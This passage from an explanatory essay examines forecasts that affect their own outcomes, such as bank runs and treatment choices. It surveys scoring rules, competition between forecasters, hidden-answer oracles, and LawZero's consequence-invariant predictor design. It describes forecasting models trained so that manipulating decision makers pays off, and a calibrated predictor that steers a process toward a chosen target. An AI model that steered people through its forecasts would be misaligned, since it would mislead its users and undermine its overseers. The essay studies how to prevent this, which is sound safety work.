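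The general theorem assumes at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no forecaster can gain by departing from it alone. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen knowing the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are correct. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this for every decision maker. With more than two forecasters, each one's score is compared with the average score of the others.

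Forecasts for actions that nobody takes may still be wrong, although the competition limits the error. If Ben claimed that death was certain with ordinary care, Ann could report a 19% risk to get doctors to choose that care. Under the logarithmic score, Ben would receive an infinite penalty when the first patient survived and Ann a finite one, so the claim is too risky for Ben. Under the Brier score, his error is small and Ann couldn't gain by exposing it. A decision maker who wants accurate forecasts of several actions can choose among them at random. Unlike Chen's method, this never requires taking an action that the decision maker would refuse if they knew the truth.

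The actions also have to be specific enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant before deciding what to order. A forecast that they will dislike a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which they then dislike. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long. Hudson shows that the diner can split the list in two, ask the competing forecasters which half contains the best dish, and repeat with that half. About ten comparisons are enough for a thousand dishes.

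Hudson tested competition in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a randomly generated neural network to set the true probabilities. The forecasting models were trained by gradient descent that accounted for how their forecasts affected the decision, so the training rewarded manipulation. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When each model competed against a copy of itself, accuracy rose for all the actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

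A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecasts' effects. These results support the theorem in a small artificial world, but Hudson didn't test the method on real data.

The assumption that forecasters know the same things is hard to meet, and the method can fail without it. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that the usual treatment has a 40% death rate. A newer treatment has a 45% death rate, but only Ann knows this, and Ben thinks the rate is 90%. If both report what they believe, doctors choose the usual treatment and their scores tie. If Ann instead reports 39% for the newer treatment, doctors choose it, and her score beats Ben's by about 0.20 on average. She gains by steering doctors to the worse treatment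 because she knows more about it than Ben does. Hudson suggests that this is less of a concern when both forecasters are versions of one model, since they are likely to know much the same things.

### Paying for good outcomes, or only for error

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result: if people might respond to conditional forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees a correct forecast even for the action taken. In Othman and Sandholm's model, by contrast, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, so an analyst has no reason to misreport that action's risk.

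The proof relies on people who respond perversely to forecasts. Suppose one action leads to an infection 50% of the time and another 10% of the time. People take the first action if both forecasts are correct to within a percentage point, and the second action otherwise. An honest analyst therefore leads people to take the first action and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An analyst who reports 12% for the second action gets people to take it and has an expected score of about 0.09. Few real audiences behave like this, but the example matters because a rule that works for every audience must also work for this one.

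Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the result. The first applies when the decision maker picks the action with the highest expected value and can put a value on each outcome. The forecaster's score is the value of the outcome plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the intensive care unit, an analyst might get one point if the patient survives, plus half of (1 − the squared error). Honest forecasts earn her 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22 points on average. If she steers doctors to ordinary care, she can earn at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.56. For this to work in general, the largest possible bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions.

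This approach lets the forecast keep influencing the outcome but makes the forecaster want what the decision maker wants. It works well when success is easy to define, as with survival. Hudson objects that people usually find it hard to put a value on every outcome, and that outcomes can change what people value or how they report it. For example, a forecaster paid according to customer satisfaction would have a reason to influence customers' answers to the satisfaction survey.

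The second way is to score forecasters only on their error. They exaggerate because the Brier score also rewards predictable outcomes, so removing that part of the score would remove their reason to exaggerate. A scorer can separate the two parts using two outcomes, but not one.

Suppose an analyst gives two unconnected banks the same report *p*, and each then has the chance *f*(*p*) = 0.56 + 0.2*p* of suffering a run. For each bank, the scorer subtracts the report from the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, and then multiplies the two results. If the report is 0.70, the product is 0.09 if both banks suffer runs, 0.49 if neither does, and −0.21 if only one does. The true chance is also 0.70, so the average is

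0.49 × 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.49 − 0.42 × 0.21 = 0.

In general, the average penalty is (*f*(*p*) − *p*)². The exaggerated report of 0.767, which had the best Brier score, now has an average penalty of about 0.0028, so the analyst does best by reporting 0.70. Boeken and colleagues' formula for larger groups amounts to averaging this product over every pair of cases.

The forecast can affect these banks as much as before, and the forecaster can know exactly how. The method only stops rewarding the forecaster for making outcomes more predictable. It needs at least two independent cases that get the same report, so it suits hospital patients better than elections. If one bank's failure can set off another's, the two errors tend to have the same sign, so even a correct report is penalized on average. The method also can't test forecasts for actions that nobody takes, and it leaves the forecaster indifferent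 between correct reports, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the newspaper's bank, which all have an average penalty of zero.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a design for AI systems that answer questions. A random device occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone until the outcome is known. The system's reward depends on its accuracy only on those occasions and is fixed the rest of the time. Since an answer that people read never affects the reward, the system gains no reward by influencing them.

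Suppose the device hides one forecast in a hundred for the bank with a baseline run risk of 0.2 and the response 0.2 + 0.6*p*. When a forecast is hidden, the chance of a run is 0.2, so the system does best to report 0.2 every time. But depositors read the other 99 forecasts, and a published forecast of 0.2 raises the chance of a run to 0.32, so those forecasts are too low.

Heitzig sees a basic flaw in questions that ask what would happen if the answer had no effect. Someone who has read the answer is no longer in the situation it describes, and they knew this would be so when they asked. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong situation. He prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer. More than one answer to that question may be correct, so he would report a set of correct answers.

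The objection is right about the depositors, who want to know whether their bank will survive after they have all read the forecast. But sometimes people want to know what would happen without the forecast, as when a town asks how high the river will rise if nobody builds a flood wall. For tides or eclipses, the answer is the same either way because the forecast doesn't affect them.

Combining hidden answers with conditional forecasts would go further. Suppose the hospital hides the analyst's forecasts for a few patients, and doctors toss a coin to decide whether to give each of them the drug. Her score depends only on these patients, so she can't affect whether her forecast with the drug or the one without it gets checked, and she does best to report both honestly. If forecasts affect infections only through the drug, they are just as correct when doctors read them. This is close to an ordinary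 clinical trial and has the same drawback, in that some patients don't get a drug that would have helped them.

The occasions when the forecast is hidden also have to resemble those when it is published. If depositors expect a bulletin every Monday, a missing one may alarm them more than anything it could have contained.

### Asking about every possible answer

Another kind of hypothetical question avoids Heitzig's objection because it is about worlds in which people have read an answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking a system how likely an event would be if its answer were *q*, for many values of *q*. In the newspaper's bank example, the replies would trace out the whole response function, and someone other than the system could then find the reports for which *f*(*q*) = *q*.

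But the newspaper publishes only one number, so outcomes test only one of the replies. The others are like the analyst's forecasts for treatments that nobody chose. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem. A system may be able to infer the missing answers from similar cases, such as banks that received other forecasts, if those banks respond in the same way.

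### Training without a stake in the consequences

These questions are part of a larger design by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the design's safety. The central component is a *predictor*, which learns from a fixed dataset and gives probabilities for statements about the world. Its target is the probabilities someone would reach by starting from a broad range of theories and updating correctly on that data.

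The main restriction on training, *consequence-invariance*, forbids engineers to reward, penalize or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have, or would have, once people use them. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions, because searching for the best-scoring version could otherwise undo a stop-gradient. Engineers may add what they observe after an answer to the data for a future predictor, but only as one more fact to explain.

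The predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, so it can estimate the chance of a bank run if the newspaper publishes 0.1 or 0.9. A separate program, the *scaffold*, looks for an answer that would still be correct once released. If there are several, it uses a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In this example, that rule would select 0.1. If no answer would be correct, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest error. It can also withhold an answer that would raise the chance of a specified harm too much.

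Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence-invariance with a marker on a number line. At each step the marker moves one place left or right, and the chance that it moves right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 and remain perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below +5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above.

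The formal definition excludes this by considering ways to relabel the future that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the example. A consequence-invariant predictor must give corresponding answers to corresponding questions, so if it forecasts a 75% chance of moving right from −3, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving left from +3. Steering to +5 requires moving right from both places, so the definition rules it out.

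Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards zero would still be possible, because zero is its own mirror image. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. This matters in realistic cases, such as whether a bank fails. Failure and survival are not mirror images, and it is hard to say which relabelling of the future would swap them while leaving everything else equally probable. Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance of the training process, but not of every predictor it produces along the way, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. They also concede that the formal property is difficult to verify by testing a system's behaviour.

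Under consequence-invariance, a forecast's effects on the outcome don't influence which forecaster is selected. If a forecaster's answers favour one outcome, that isn't because the outcome earned it a reward. Forecasts still affect outcomes, so the marker moves right more often when the forecast is higher, and depositors still run when they read 0.9.

### What the safety argument assumes

A predictor could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated predictors with about the same training error. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. How reassuring the bound is depends almost entirely on whether these two quantities are small.

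Bengio and colleagues argue that the first is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of comparable predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small mainly because the example does assume it. A single flaw, such as a failure to recognize one kind of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

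They argue that the second quantity should be small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors. That is plausible, but in practice nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Researchers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

The argument also depends on how the training data is selected and prepared. Before training, a program has to separate established facts from things people have merely said, so that "the Earth is flat" enters the data as a claim by a particular source. Bengio and colleagues specify what this program should achieve but don't provide it. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a harmful predictor, and their claims about accuracy apply when there is enough data and computing power.

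They say the safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, dangers that the data don't reveal, systems that pursue goals with the predictor's help, or several predictors whose answers affect one another. It only partly addresses the possibility that a system contains information that doesn't appear in its answers.

The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A predictor with no preference about the newspaper's bank would correctly report that a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate if published, and someone who wanted the bank to fail could then publish 0.9.
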